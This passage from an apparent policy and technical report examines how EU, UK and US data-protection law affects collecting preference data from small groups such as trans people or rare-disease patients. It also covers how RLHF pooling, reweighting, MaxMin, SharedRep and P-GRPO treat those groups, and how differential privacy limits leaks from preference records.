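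The reference to prohibited discrimination also favours some groups over others. EU law bans ethnic discrimination in the sale of goods and services, but its directives on religion, disability and sexual orientation mainly cover employment. If a commercial chatbot serves both groups badly, a Sámi user may have a claim under EU discrimination directives that a Buddhist user does not have. To help the Buddhist user, a developer would have to show harm to a fundamental right instead.

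The new rule is wider than the old in one respect. Van Bekkum read Article 10(5) as covering only bias in the data used to develop a system, not bias that arises from the algorithm or the way people use it. The paragraph on other models has no such restriction. It also gives special weight to cases in which a system's outputs become its later inputs. That description fits a language model that ranks answers for training its successors.

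On the most defensible reading, Article 4a allows developers to audit how a model serves a small group and to use targeted training to repair harms to the group's rights, but not to collect data on the group's preferences in general. The article is only a few months old, and a court may draw the line elsewhere. The strict necessity requirement also means that a developer has to specify the bias before collecting the data, though often only members of the group could identify it. A sensible way to start would be to interview a few volunteers on the basis of consent.

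### Outside raters and published datasets

Developers usually buy comparisons from data vendors, and condition (d) makes that difficult. The GDPR distinguishes third parties from processors, which are contractors that handle data only on a company's instructions. Article 4a refers to "other parties", which might include both. If the phrase includes processors, a developer relying on the article couldn't send prompts from people with a rare disease to a vendor's raters, or let the vendor keep a list of which raters belong to the group. If it doesn't, a vendor with the right contract could receive the prompts and keep the list.

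A developer may find it easier to receive data than to pass it on. Van Bekkum thinks a provider could still obtain data, possibly in anonymised form, from a body that collected it lawfully, such as a national statistics office. By the same logic, a patient organisation might gather comparisons from consenting members and give them to a developer, who would have to keep them in-house. A developer could also store the membership labels separately and send raters only the text, as long as the text doesn't reveal who wrote it.

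A dataset built under Article 4a couldn't be open to everyone as PRISM is, because the article bars others from accessing the data and requires its deletion once the bias is corrected. Li and colleagues could do their audit only because PRISM was public. Under Article 4a, the company that made the model would often be the only one able to examine it, and every other company would have to approach the same few people again. Getting volunteers' consent to publication avoids this problem, but it means asking much more of them.

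The deletion duty is also a problem for developers who retrain their models, because a bias corrected in one model can return in the next. Van Bekkum believes the legislators deliberately excluded continuous monitoring from the old exception, so that companies would have no reason to keep sensitive data forever. A developer would have to justify and collect a new sample for each new model.

It is less clear whether deletion must extend to the trained model. Condition (e) concerns data, but in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract the group's records from a reward model, deleting the original files would not be enough.

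### The case for and against an exception

The main argument for letting developers use sensitive data is that they can't find discrimination without it. Van Bekkum illustrates this with a simplified version of a real Dutch case. A government agency wants to find students who falsely claim to live away from home in order to receive a larger grant. Its system uses the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. None of these is ethnicity, but any of them might correlate with it, and the agency can only find out by comparing them with the students' ethnicities. Published figures for each postal code wouldn't be enough, because they describe all residents rather than the students who receive grants. Similarly, a reward model can still give low scores to answers that people of a certain religion prefer after the raters' religion is removed from the data, and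 the removal hides this pattern from developers.

A list of people's sensitive traits is itself dangerous, however. Dutch population registers recorded residents' religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. A leaked file of trans raters could do serious harm today, even if its owner had collected it with good intentions. Van Bekkum acknowledges that methods for preventing discrimination in AI are still immature, so the group may also take on the risk without receiving the benefit. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarises a February 2026 joint opinion in which the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called for strict limits on using sensitive data to correct bias. The six conditions partly meet that demand.

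Article 4a also has a practical drawback for small populations, because it allows a developer to use membership labels but the developer still has to get them. Van Bekkum lists asking people, appealing for donated data and inferring membership from other information as possible sources. If the developer asks people, explicit consent will often be available, so the exception adds little. Most people labelled as members by inference will be outsiders. Even a classifier that is right 99% of the time for both members and non-members would flag about ten outsiders for every member it correctly flagged, if the group made up 0.1% of the population. The exception is most useful where reliable labels already exist and asking everyone again would leave out the people who most need protection. A hospital that runs a chatbot for its own patients might have such labels.

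### What would the pending GDPR changes do?

Article 4a came from the AI part of the EU's "Digital Omnibus". The other part, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding an exception to Article 9, as point (k), for developing and operating AI. The Council of European Dentists reproduces the wording in CED (2026). Developers relying on the exception would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data, and would have to remove any they found in their datasets or models unless removal took disproportionate effort.

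The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate laws, announced its own position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the Council's version covers only sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. Companies may not collect such data on purpose. They must delete what they find or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

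This exception is meant for text scraped from the web, and it would not help a developer learn what a small group prefers. It could even remove the group from the data. Suppose a company discovers that some of its comparisons came from people who had mentioned having Parkinson's disease. If it held those records only under the new exception, it would have to delete them. It could keep them lawfully only by obtaining explicit consent or relying on another exception, such as Article 4a.

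Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on a law and economics blog, supports the proposal and a companion rule confirming that companies may develop AI on the basis of legitimate interest. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine a law designed to treat all technologies alike. The privacy group noyb mainly criticises the companion rule, which the Council has kept as Article 88bis. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that this rule would let companies use virtually all the personal data they have gathered over decades without asking anyone. Cornelißen interprets the rule as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against people's rights and still allowing people to object.

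The Council's text also includes a new article on pseudonymised data, which may matter more to small populations. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states refused the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. They added Article 25a instead. Under it, coded records would not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them, although contractors processing data on someone else's behalf would still be bound by the GDPR. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2025. A patient organisation could then keep the key linking codes to patients and pass the comparisons to a developer, for whom Article 9 would no longer apply. But this works only if the developer can't tell who the raters are, which is hardest to guarantee for a small group, especially when the prompts are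 full of personal detail.

None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the final negotiations begin. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026), a deadline that will almost certainly be missed. *Data Privacy Ranking*, by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of Parliament, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) found the political camps still far apart in October. In November a broad coalition urged members of Parliament not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, in an appeal published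 by the French human rights league LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, including Article 9, but it has long had a broader exception for monitoring equality. Since 2018 the Data Protection Act has allowed organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation without consent in order to review whether different groups receive equal treatment. They may not use the data to make decisions about particular individuals, and must stop using a person's data if that person asks in writing. A British developer could therefore check a model for unequal treatment well before the EU had Article 4a.

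The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors. It usually doesn't apply to an AI company that asks volunteers about their illnesses directly. Some states have stricter laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent before a company collects health data that it doesn't need for a service the person requested. The Act covers data about gender-affirming care and health information that a company infers from other data, so a company could not avoid the Act by guessing who belongs to a group.

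Data protection law has separate rules for children, which matter here because many rare diseases begin in childhood. Where an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for users under 16, though member states can lower the age to 13, as the UK has done. American federal law requires parental consent before online services collect personal data from children under 13. A developer can meet these requirements, but has to find and persuade both a parent and a child, so it is much simpler to leave out everyone under 18, as PRISM did.

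### How much of the gap does the law cause?

Article 9 doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap, since American rater pools are not much better than European ones. For example, Anthropic's early red-teamers were all in the United States, yet almost none reported being Native American or non-binary.

Groups that Article 9 doesn't protect are missing too. OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT raters found no older people, although age is not special category data, and no privacy law kept PRISM from recruiting more participants born in India. Cost, convenience and the use of existing online workforces better explain such gaps, and they presumably affect sensitive groups as well. A group's small size matters even more, because repealing Article 9 would not make its members more likely to appear in a random panel.

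The law has a much larger effect on members who are already in the data without a label. A European chat service can't simply infer which users are trans or have a rare disease and then compare how well its model serves them. Until July 2026, a developer whose model was not high-risk had no exception designed for such a check, and the Dutch dating app case shows that this could block a correction that a public body wanted. Article 4a now gives developers a narrow exception, but they still need reliable labels to run the check.

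The law can also discourage companies from asking questions that it allows. A company that breaches Article 9 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and Article 4a doesn't require the maker of an ordinary chat assistant to look for bias at all. A cautious legal department may well decide that it is safest not to ask about religion or health, even where consent would make asking lawful.

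The size of these effects is uncertain. A proper test would recruit the same groups in the EU and the United States, with the same questions and pay, and compare how many people took part. It might also show that the law helps participation. Some PRISM participants declined to state their religion even though the researchers had asked properly. People with more to fear from disclosure may be willing to answer only if they trust that anyone who misuses their answers will be punished under the law.

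## What happens to a small group's preferences in training?

Suppose a developer finds some members of a small group, gets their consent and adds their comparisons to the training data. The finished model may still not reflect their preferences, because ordinary training gives every comparison the same weight and fits a single reward model for everyone.

### How pooling hides a preference

Take two responses to the same prompt. Most people prefer response A with probability 0.7, but members of the group prefer it with probability 0.1. If the group supplies a share $s$ of the comparisons, a reward model trained on all of them learns the pooled probability:

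$$P = 0.7(1-s) + 0.1s$$

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap between A and B is then $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$.

| Group's share of comparisons | Pooled probability of preferring A | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.847 |
| 0.1% | 0.6994 | 0.844 |
| 1% | 0.694 | 0.819 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.575 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.323 |
| One third | 0.5 | 0 |

A reward model trained on the group alone would score B about 2.2 points higher than A. If the group supplies 0.1% of the comparisons, it only reduces A's lead from 0.847 to 0.844. B scores higher only if the group supplies more than a third of the comparisons.

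Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward can't fit groups that differ in this way. The minimum mismatch they derive between the pooled reward and a group's own reward grows with how unusual the group's preferences are. It is also proportional to $1-s$, so raising a group's share $s$ from 0.1% to 1% lowers it by less than 1%. In their experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, the second still made up about 9% of users, but accuracy on its choices fell to 42%, which is below chance. Accuracy for the majority was 72%.

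Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the majority's lead. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. With the penalty strength $\beta$ set to 1, the trained model still writes B about 30% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes B about once in 4,800 answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which training has no penalty and even the slightest majority gets its response every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this kind of narrowing "preference collapse". A stronger penalty would preserve some B answers, but the model would give them to users at random, so hardly any would reach the people who want them.

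### How many members does a developer need?

To treat the group separately, the developer has to learn what it prefers. If $n$ independent members choose between two responses, the 95% margin of error on the share who prefer A is at most $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the margin within 10 percentage points therefore takes about 96 people, and keeping it within 20 points takes about 24. With five people, the margin can be as large as about 44 points.

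These margins are for an evenly divided group, which is the worst case. A much smaller sample can detect a strong preference. If 90% of members prefer B, a random sample of five will have a majority for B 99% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, that falls to 68%. Five members may be enough to reveal an objection that nearly everyone shares, but they are a poor guide to anything the group disagrees on.

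The required sample is somewhat smaller when it makes up a large part of the whole group. For a community of 200 adults, a margin of error of ten points requires about 65 people instead of 96, which is still about a third of the community.

It is tempting to make up for a shortage of people by asking each one more questions. But a rater who dislikes long answers may mark down all 50 of the long answers she sees, and the fiftieth rating reveals little about anyone else. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If $n$ people give $m$ answers each, the number of independent answers they are worth is:

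$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the within-person correlation. It is 0 if two answers from one person are no more alike than answers from two different people, and 1 if a person's first answer determines all the rest. The table uses an assumed value of 0.2, though the real value would depend on the subject.

| People | Answers each | Total answers | Worth in independent answers |
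|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 86 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 111 |
| 24 | 500 | 12,000 | 119 |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 429 |

Twenty-four people can never provide the equivalent of more than 120 independent answers, however long they work. This count applies only to averages over many questions, such as how often a reward model agrees with the group. On any single question, the developer has answers from only 24 people.

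The same arithmetic limits audits of a finished model. Suppose a reward model agrees with most people's choices 70% of the time, and an auditor wants to know whether it does ten points worse for the group. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shortfall at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 172 independent answers. Because each member's answers are correlated, that takes 38 members giving 50 answers each. Detecting a five-point shortfall takes 146 members. Twenty-four members would be too few for either test. At the same correlation, the 140 or so pairs from PRISM's three Sikh raters are worth only about 14 independent answers, so the margin of error is about 26 points instead of eight.

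The members whose answers trained a model should not also audit it, since a model that suits them may not suit other members. If the developer splits 24 members in half, one half for training and the other for the audit, the audit has 12 people. Their 600 answers carry about as much information as 56 independent answers, which gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Noise added for privacy makes such margins wider.

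### Giving the group's comparisons more weight

The simplest remedy is reweighting, in which the developer multiplies the loss on each of the group's comparisons by a number $w$. The group's effective share becomes:

$$\frac{ws}{ws + 1 - s}$$

For a 0.1% group to reach a third of the total weight, $w$ has to be about 500. A member's careless click then counts as much as 500 clicks by other people, and so does a click by an outsider the developer mislabelled as a member. Weights this uneven also make the data less informative. By a standard approximation, 100,000 comparisons that include 100 from the group would be only about as informative as 900 equally weighted ones.

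*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighting on users with five types of preference. Three minority types each made up 5% of users, and the two majority types made up 25% and 60%. The table gives the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | Minority types | Majority types |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one reward for everyone | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 69.7% | 78.4% |
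| Personalised and reweighted | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Personalised, then trained further on minority data alone | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The personalised model learns a numerical profile of each user, and this accounts for most of the improvement. Reweighting raised results by three points for the minority types and lowered them by two for the majority. On a second dataset, where the minority was the 15% of users with the least common tastes, reweighting helped both groups slightly.

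PAFO first trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the right specialist's judgement on each comparison. The developer needs group labels only during training. The single model is a good compromise between the two sides, but even the smallest group here had 50 times the 0.1% group's share of users. A personalised model also needs a history of each user's choices, which carries the privacy risk described earlier.

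### Putting the worst-off group first

A developer can instead train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons, so that the majority's comparisons don't outweigh a smaller group's. A patient organisation could train its own reward model and share only the scores, as in some forms of federated learning. But a small group's model has very little data to learn from. The bound on its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so for a group that supplies 0.1% of the comparisons, the bound is about 32 times as wide as for the full dataset.

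The developer also has to turn several rewards into one language model. MaxMin-RLHF, which dates from 2024, does this with a worst-group objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. In each round of training, the developer scores the language model's current answers with every group's reward model and finds the group with the lowest average reward. The next update then raises that group's reward. Chakraborty and colleagues took the idea from an egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

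This formula does not include the size of a group. In the earlier example, suppose that A and B have rewards of 0.42 and −0.42 for most people, and −1.10 and 1.10 for the group. Ignoring the penalty, a model trained on the worst-group objective would write each response half the time, whether the group is 0.1% of the population or 40%. A model trained to maximise the average reward would write A every time if the group were less than about 28% of the population.

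This result depends on an unstated choice of scale. Preference comparisons determine only the difference between two rewards, so adding one point to both of the group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. But the added point makes the group look better off, and under the same objective the model then writes A 83% of the time. A developer therefore has to decide how to compare satisfaction between groups before applying the rule, because collecting more preference comparisons can't settle that question.

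In tests with a 7-billion-parameter language model, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The model trained with MaxMin won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained on one reward from an equal mix of users won 56% and 52%, and one trained on a ten-to-one mix won 55% and 45%. But the reward models for MaxMin came from an equal mix, so these results don't show how well it works when one group is much smaller. A smaller experiment did include a minority, which made up 20% of the data.

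### What happens below 20%?

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested MaxMin with smaller minorities and found that it does badly when the worst-off group is also a minority. In a repeat of the earlier small experiment, the minority needed a share of about 20% before its results came close to the majority's.

They also proposed a remedy, which they compared with MaxMin on two tasks. In the first, a model continued film reviews. The simulated majority wanted short text, while the minority mainly wanted positive text and cared less about length. In the second, a model solved school maths problems. The majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed explanations, though both groups gave some credit for a correct answer. The table shows how well the outputs suited the minority; higher scores are better.

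| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When the researchers gave MaxMin the groups' true rewards, the minority scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on maths. The low scores in the table therefore come largely from poor estimates of what the minority wants, and giving priority to the worst-off group does little to help it if its reward model is wrong.

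SharedRep-RLHF improves the estimates by assuming that groups have something in common. It describes each answer by a few traits and gives each group its own weights for them:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} \, t_k(x,y)$$

The traits $t_k$ are the same for everyone, so the system can learn them from the whole dataset. It used two traits for film reviews and 16 for maths. Only the group's $K$ weights have to be learned from its own comparisons, which takes much less data than training a full reward model. This approach suits a minority that cares about the same things as other people but weighs them differently. It is less promising for an Indigenous nation's rules about sacred knowledge, because other people's comparisons may contain no trait that corresponds to those rules.

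SharedRep did better at every minority share up to 10%, but on maths MaxMin was ahead at 15% and 20%. In a third test, on chat answers, the minority's score at a 1% share rose from −0.038 to 0.017, but the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority was already the worse-off group by this measure. At a 1% share, the minority supplied about 100 of the 10,000 examples, and a 0.1% group would supply ten. Every rater in these tests was a scoring formula, so members of a group always agreed. Real members would sometimes disagree, which would make their preferences harder to estimate.

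### Judging progress by each group's own history

A more recent method changes how reinforcement learning scores an answer. Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where "group" means a batch of answers to one prompt. It compares each answer's reward with the batch average and makes the better answers more likely. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Apple propose P-GRPO, which uses a different baseline:

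$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $R$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards so far for users with preference $p$. Suppose one group's rewards have averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a new batch of answers scores 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46. GRPO makes the first two answers less likely because they are below the batch average. P-GRPO makes all four more likely because they are above the group's past average. The language model is also given a description of the user, so it can learn different answers for different groups, whereas MaxMin aims for one compromise.

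The Apple team gives an example of the problem with pass-or-fail rewards. Under GRPO, groups whose answers pass 10% or 90% of the time produce a learning signal only 60% as strong as a group whose answers pass half the time. The P-GRPO formula gives the same figures for this example, so the evidence for P-GRPO has to come from its experiments.

Wang and colleagues sorted about 6,000 people into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, and used their viewing histories to train a model to pick which of four films each person watched next. P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%, but the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters only narrowed from 12.5 percentage points to 11.3. With 20 clusters the gap was 6.9 points. With 50 clusters, which average about 120 people each, it grew to 26.9 points, which they attribute to a shortage of examples. P-GRPO also doesn't increase a group's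 share of the training prompts, so a 0.1% group would still account for roughly one update in a thousand.

Replacing half the cluster labels with random ones reduced accuracy only to 74.3% and left the gap at 12.0 points. But those errors were spread over ten clusters. In a 0.1% group, mislabelled outsiders would soon outnumber the real members, as in the earlier classifier example.

### Can a developer infer the groups?

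Reweighting, worst-group objectives and P-GRPO all require a developer to know which group each comparison came from. Some researchers try to infer the groups from raters' choices instead of asking. The method in MaxMin-RLHF assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that person's choices, retrains the reward models on their assigned raters, and repeats. In three tests it sorted every rater correctly by the fourth round, but each test had two groups of equal size.

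Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, grouped 60 simulated raters by the style of answer they preferred and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, but overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6. They call two of the three groups minorities, although each group had 20 raters.

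These experiments don't show that clustering can find a very small population. An algorithm that looks for three or ten clusters will probably put a 0.1% group with the larger group it most resembles. There is also a mathematical limit, since Kim and colleagues show that different populations can produce identical pooled comparisons. If 64% of choices favour A, for example, a tenth of raters may strongly reject it, or everyone may mildly favour it.

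Their method therefore works out which group sizes are consistent with the data, then aims to give each group's favourite response roughly in proportion to the group's size. This needs no labels, and it limits how much any group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But the favourite response of a 0.1% group would be given only about once in a thousand answers, and nearly always to people outside the group.

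A developer needs several linked choices from each person to identify a tiny group, and those choices can reveal who belongs to it. In the earlier example, ten informative choices raised the probability that a rater belonged to the group from 0.1% to 98%. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) includes a variant in which a language model infers sensitive attributes from the prompt. Applying this variant to the software engineer's question about Parkinson's medication would produce a health label without the user's consent.

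### How much weight should a small group have?

There are good reasons not to let a tiny group steer a model that everyone uses. If a developer weights the 0.1% group heavily enough to make B the standard response, the share of people who get the response they prefer falls from 70% to 30%. Heavy weights also make abuse more likely, because anyone who falsely claims membership gains the influence of hundreds of people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists protecting minority values without enabling such manipulation as an unsolved problem.

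Counting everyone equally is a moral choice, and so is weighting groups equally, optimising for the worst-off group or letting users choose (*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026). *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that maximising the average can leave one group with almost nothing, even when another solution would have met both groups' needs.

The best reply to the objection follows a suggestion by Ouyang and colleagues and gives a small group extra weight only where its members are affected. Trans people have a special claim when the question is whether a letter to an employer should mention someone's transition, but Buddhists have no such claim over how long a model's answers about cooking should be. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating raters as a source of evidence and treating them as people with the authority to decide.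 Both views support giving trans raters extra weight on the letter, because they are more likely to recognise the harm and are the ones who would suffer it.

A reward model can learn a small group's preferences on a particular subject because its score depends on the prompt. Suppose 50 of 100,000 training prompts are about disclosing someone's gender transition. The developer could send those 50 to trans raters and leave the rest to the general panel. Even if the trans raters disagreed with the majority every time, their choices would directly change the outcome on only 0.05% of the prompts. The developer would need to record that a few dozen consenting raters are trans, but would not need to know whether any user is, because the protection would apply to any prompt on the subject, whoever wrote it.

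Members may already write many of the prompts on such a subject. If one in 20 prompts from a 0.1% group concerns it, compared with one in 20,000 from everyone else, members write about half of the prompts on the subject. If they also rated the answers to their own prompts, they would pass the one-third threshold without extra weight. Members lose this advantage when outsiders on a paid panel judge those answers.

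Someone still has to decide which prompts affect the group, and other people may also have a stake in them. Parents of children with a rare disease, for example, ask many of the questions about it, and their interests can differ from those of adult patients. Members of the group also disagree. In the pooling example, one in ten preferred A. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) considers giving people more say when they have more at stake, and argues that a numerical weight can't by itself settle questions of rights. If revealing someone's transition violates their privacy, a majority that doesn't mind shouldn't be able to outvote them, whatever the weights.

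Selecting prompts by subject also misses prompts that affect a group without mentioning the subject. A trans user may ask for an ordinary cover letter, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may add a detail that reveals that they are trans. A subject filter would not send that prompt to trans raters. A general rule against adding personal history that the user didn't ask to include would cover this case, and most other users would probably want the same rule.

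## What can leak from preference data, and how does differential privacy limit it?

Training methods that favour a small group depend on its members sharing their comparisons. Those records can expose a member through the developer's stored files, through publication, or through the model trained on them. Differential privacy mainly addresses exposure through the model.

### What a record gives away

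In Cho and Sun's example, the details in the software engineer's prompt could identify the engineer. Deleting the prompt would not hide the Parkinson's diagnosis, because both candidate responses name the disease and one repeats that the patient is in their thirties. Even the choice between the responses reveals something, since one answers the question and the other mostly refers the engineer back to a doctor.

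Records can also expose people who never took part. HH-RLHF is a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected to make its assistant helpful and harmless. In one of its dialogues, someone asks for the home address and phone number of a named company founder. Cho and Sun had to black out an address, an email address and a phone number before printing it. A parent who asks about a child's rare disease also exposes the child.

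Participants in the PRISM dataset may still be identifiable, even though it was prepared carefully. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' identities with codes, asked them not to give names or addresses in their self-descriptions, and ran software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 texts by participants, all of them false alarms. But the researchers also published the self-descriptions and the exact words people had used for their ethnicity and religion. The 1,500 participants described their ethnicity in 264 different ways. A few common answers account for most participants, so many of the other descriptions probably belong to only one or two people. Anyone who recognises a participant from such a detail can use the code to find all of that person's conversations, which cover subjects such as abortion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships.

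Participants had agreed to this in a consent form that disclosed the public release and listed the demographic answers and self-written texts as data that could identify them. They had 14 days to withdraw their data, and the terms of use forbid attempts to re-identify anyone. Kirk and colleagues also promise to remove a person's entries on request, though they can't recall copies others have already downloaded. They acknowledge that a risk of re-identification remains.

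### What a model gives away

A developer who never publishes the comparisons may still leak them through the model. Cho and Sun point to two kinds of attack that researchers have demonstrated on language models. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. In an extraction attack, an attacker gets the model to reproduce training text they did not have.

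An attacker could use the DPO formula for membership inference on preference data. If the starting model and the trained model are both public, the attacker can compute how much training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one in a suspected record, and check whether the change is unusually large. DPO probably carries more risk than RLHF because it trains the language model directly on the private texts. RLHF uses those texts to train only the reward model, which the developer can keep private.

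Targeted recruitment makes membership inference more harmful. For most people, it would hardly matter if someone learned that their comparison had helped to train a chatbot, but if the developer collected the data only from people with Parkinson's disease, this would also reveal that the person has the disease.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one entry in a dataset can affect the result. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single entry. A randomised procedure $M$, such as a training algorithm, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results:

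$$P[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

The training would have been nearly as likely to produce any given model if a different entry had replaced the engineer's, so an attacker who studies the model can't learn much about the entry. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) sets the limit. Leaving $\delta$ aside, studying the model can multiply the odds of any suspicion about the entry by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

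| Epsilon | Odds multiplied by at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most | A 1% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | practically 100% | practically 100% |

These worst-case limits hold against any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. A real attacker will often learn much less. But at an epsilon of 8 or more, the guarantee itself offers almost no protection, and anyone who relies on it is assuming that attackers can't learn as much as it allows.

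Delta ($\delta$) allows for a small probability that the limit fails. Cho and Sun's theory is intended for a $\delta$ of about $1/n^2$ or less for $n$ records, which is about one in a billion for the 32,000 comparisons in their main experiment, but the experiment used one in 100,000. A procedure that published each record with that probability would satisfy the definition, yet have a 27% chance of exposing at least one of the 32,000. The usual training methods don't fail so abruptly, but a developer should still keep $\delta$ far below $1/n$.

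Two properties make the definition practical. Anything computed from a private result without going back to the data is just as private, so a developer can reuse a private reward model any number of times. And when several private procedures use the same data, their epsilons add up under the simplest accounting.

Differential privacy doesn't protect the original files, which staff can still read and thieves can steal. It also doesn't cover what the starting model had already learned about someone from the web, or conclusions about a group as a whole.

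### One label, one record or one person

The definition depends on what counts as an entry, and methods with the same epsilon can protect very different things.

| Unit of protection | What may differ between the two datasets | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Which of two responses the rater preferred | The prompt and both responses |
| One whole record | The prompt, both responses and the choice | Patterns across all the records from one person |
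| One person | Everything that person contributed | Facts about the group |

Protecting only the labels is enough when the prompts reveal nothing about the raters. If the developer wrote the 50 prompts about gender transition in the earlier example, only the trans raters' choices need hiding. But when a chat user writes the prompt, as the engineer did, protecting only the label hides which answer the engineer preferred and leaves the Parkinson's diagnosis in the prompt unprotected.

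Protecting whole records covers the diagnosis, but the protection weakens with each record the same person adds. If each record has an epsilon of 1, someone who contributes $k$ records is protected only at an epsilon of $k$. PRISM's participants rated answers to about 19 prompts each, so a typical participant's guarantee would be weaker than the bottom row of the earlier table. HH-RLHF is a more extreme case. If Anthropic's 28 main chat raters supplied 80% of the roughly 161,000 comparisons in the public dataset, they averaged about 4,600 each.

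To protect all of a person's data together, a developer can cap the number of records per person or limit the combined influence of each person's records. For a small group, this conflicts with the need to ask each member many questions. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) describes one existing method, AUP-RLHF, that protects all of a person's labels but leaves the prompts exposed.

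### Flipping the answer before it leaves the rater

The oldest way to hide a label is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The rater chooses between two responses, and the rater's own device then reports the true choice with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

and the opposite choice otherwise. With an epsilon of 1, the device tells the truth 73% of the time. The developer never sees the true choice, so neither a dishonest employee nor a stolen file can reveal it with certainty. Researchers call this local differential privacy, as opposed to the central kind, in which the developer holds the true data and adds randomness later.

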